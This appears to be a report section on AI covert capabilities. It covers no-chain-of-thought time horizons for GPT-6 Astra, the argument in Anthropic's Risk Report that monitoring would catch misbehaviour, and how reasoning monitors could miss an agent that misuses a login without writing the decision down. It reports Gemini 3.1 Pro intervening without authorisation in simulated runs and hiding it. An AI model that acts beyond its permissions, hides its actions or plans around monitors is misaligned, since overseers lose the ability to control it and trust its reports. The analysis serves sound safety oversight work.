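In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi criticises Anthropic for arguing that it would notice serious misbehaviour in its logs, when it found these intrusions only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Anthropic has since acknowledged to the SEC that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour.

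### Planning without written reasoning

Monitoring an agent by reading its reasoning works only if the agent writes down the thoughts that matter. Several researchers have therefore measured how hard a problem models can solve without writing any steps. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) had models answer more than 30,000 questions without a chain of thought. The questions came from 43 benchmarks, including mathematics, coding, puzzles and strategic reasoning. They then used how long the questions take people to estimate a 50% time horizon, in the same sense as METR's.

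GPT-5.5's horizon was just over three minutes. The horizons of the best models had doubled about once a year for six years, and Gould and Ward's median forecast was that they could pass seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

GPT-6 Astra seems to have exceeded that forecast within months. In September 2026, researchers ran it on 37 of the benchmarks and estimated its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though possibly as short as eight minutes or as long as an hour. The estimate is rough because many of the questions were too easy. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and a curve fitted to its results alone gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit on the estimate.

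To get a more plausible figure, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of problems that would take a person between two and 96 hours, and assumed that the model would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. When they instead left out the benchmarks that were too easy, the estimate was nine minutes. The 19-minute figure depends heavily on the assumption of total failure, and the horizon would be longer if GPT-6 Astra could solve even some of the problems that take a person several hours without writing out its reasoning.

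The model's ability was also uneven, with horizons on individual benchmarks ranging from about 15 seconds on a number puzzle to more than two hours on a monitoring task. It scored 85% without written reasoning on open-ended questions about strategic scheming, compared with 36% for GPT-5.5. These questions are more relevant to misuse than the puzzles are, but there were only 97 of them.

A person can decide in fifteen minutes whether to use an available login, and can probably also consider whether anyone would object. METR had already objected in 2025 that Anthropic's evidence on concealment did not cover simple reasoning of this kind. But a long campaign requires an agent to keep track of what it has found and change its plans over hours or days, and none of these benchmarks tests that.

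Unwritten reasoning is also much less reliable than the 50% figure suggests. With the imaginary benchmarks included, GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon was about a minute and a half. A plan that depends on several unwritten judgements in a row would often go wrong, for the same reason that other sequences of dependent steps do. A payment or login still appears in the records of the system the agent used, however little the agent writes about its plans. An operator who can no longer learn much from the reasoning has to rely on those records.

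### What developers conclude about covert harm

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on arguments from inability, disposition and monitoring, and the first supports the other two. Its opening claim is that Anthropic's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. According to thezvi, the evidence is that the models do poorly in tests of reasoning without written steps, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave.

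Anthropic argues that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to exist without its knowledge. It is less confident that it would know about misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. It also argues that a model trying to cause harm would probably need several attempts, and that staff would probably detect at least one through monitoring and respond. If misalignment were both widespread and unknown, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm.

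Both arguments would be much weaker if the models could act covertly. A clean record would then be weak evidence of disposition, and monitors might catch nothing even after repeated attempts. Anthropic accepts this, as thezvi notes, and says many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities were false.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its rating of this risk to "low". The limitations Anthropic lists include that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, describes another limitation, that models may understand how people test and monitor them better than Anthropic's researchers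 think. This would make a model's poor result on a concealment test less reassuring.

Anthropic's conclusion covers its own models, so the estimate for GPT-6 Astra does not contradict it. The estimate makes the warning about sudden change more credible, because if the 15-to-40-minute estimate is right, the horizon rose roughly fivefold or more between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Outside support for Anthropic's conclusion is limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's report for METR's review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes METR's verdict as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

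It is hard to establish how inclined AI models are to hide their actions. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes a simulated research job in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authorisation in 19 of 20 runs and hid the intervention in 11. The researchers chose scenarios likely to produce failures, so these rates don't apply to everyday work, but the runs show that a current model will sometimes conceal what it has done without needing a long plan.

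OpenAI's system card compares how often GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol overstep their scope, but does not measure whether Astra could hide misuse if it tried. OpenAI believes its new monitoring of agents' reasoning would have caught the Hugging Face attack early, but its agents had discussed that attack at length on a message board. The monitoring would be less useful against an agent that quickly decided to misuse a login and did not write the decision down.
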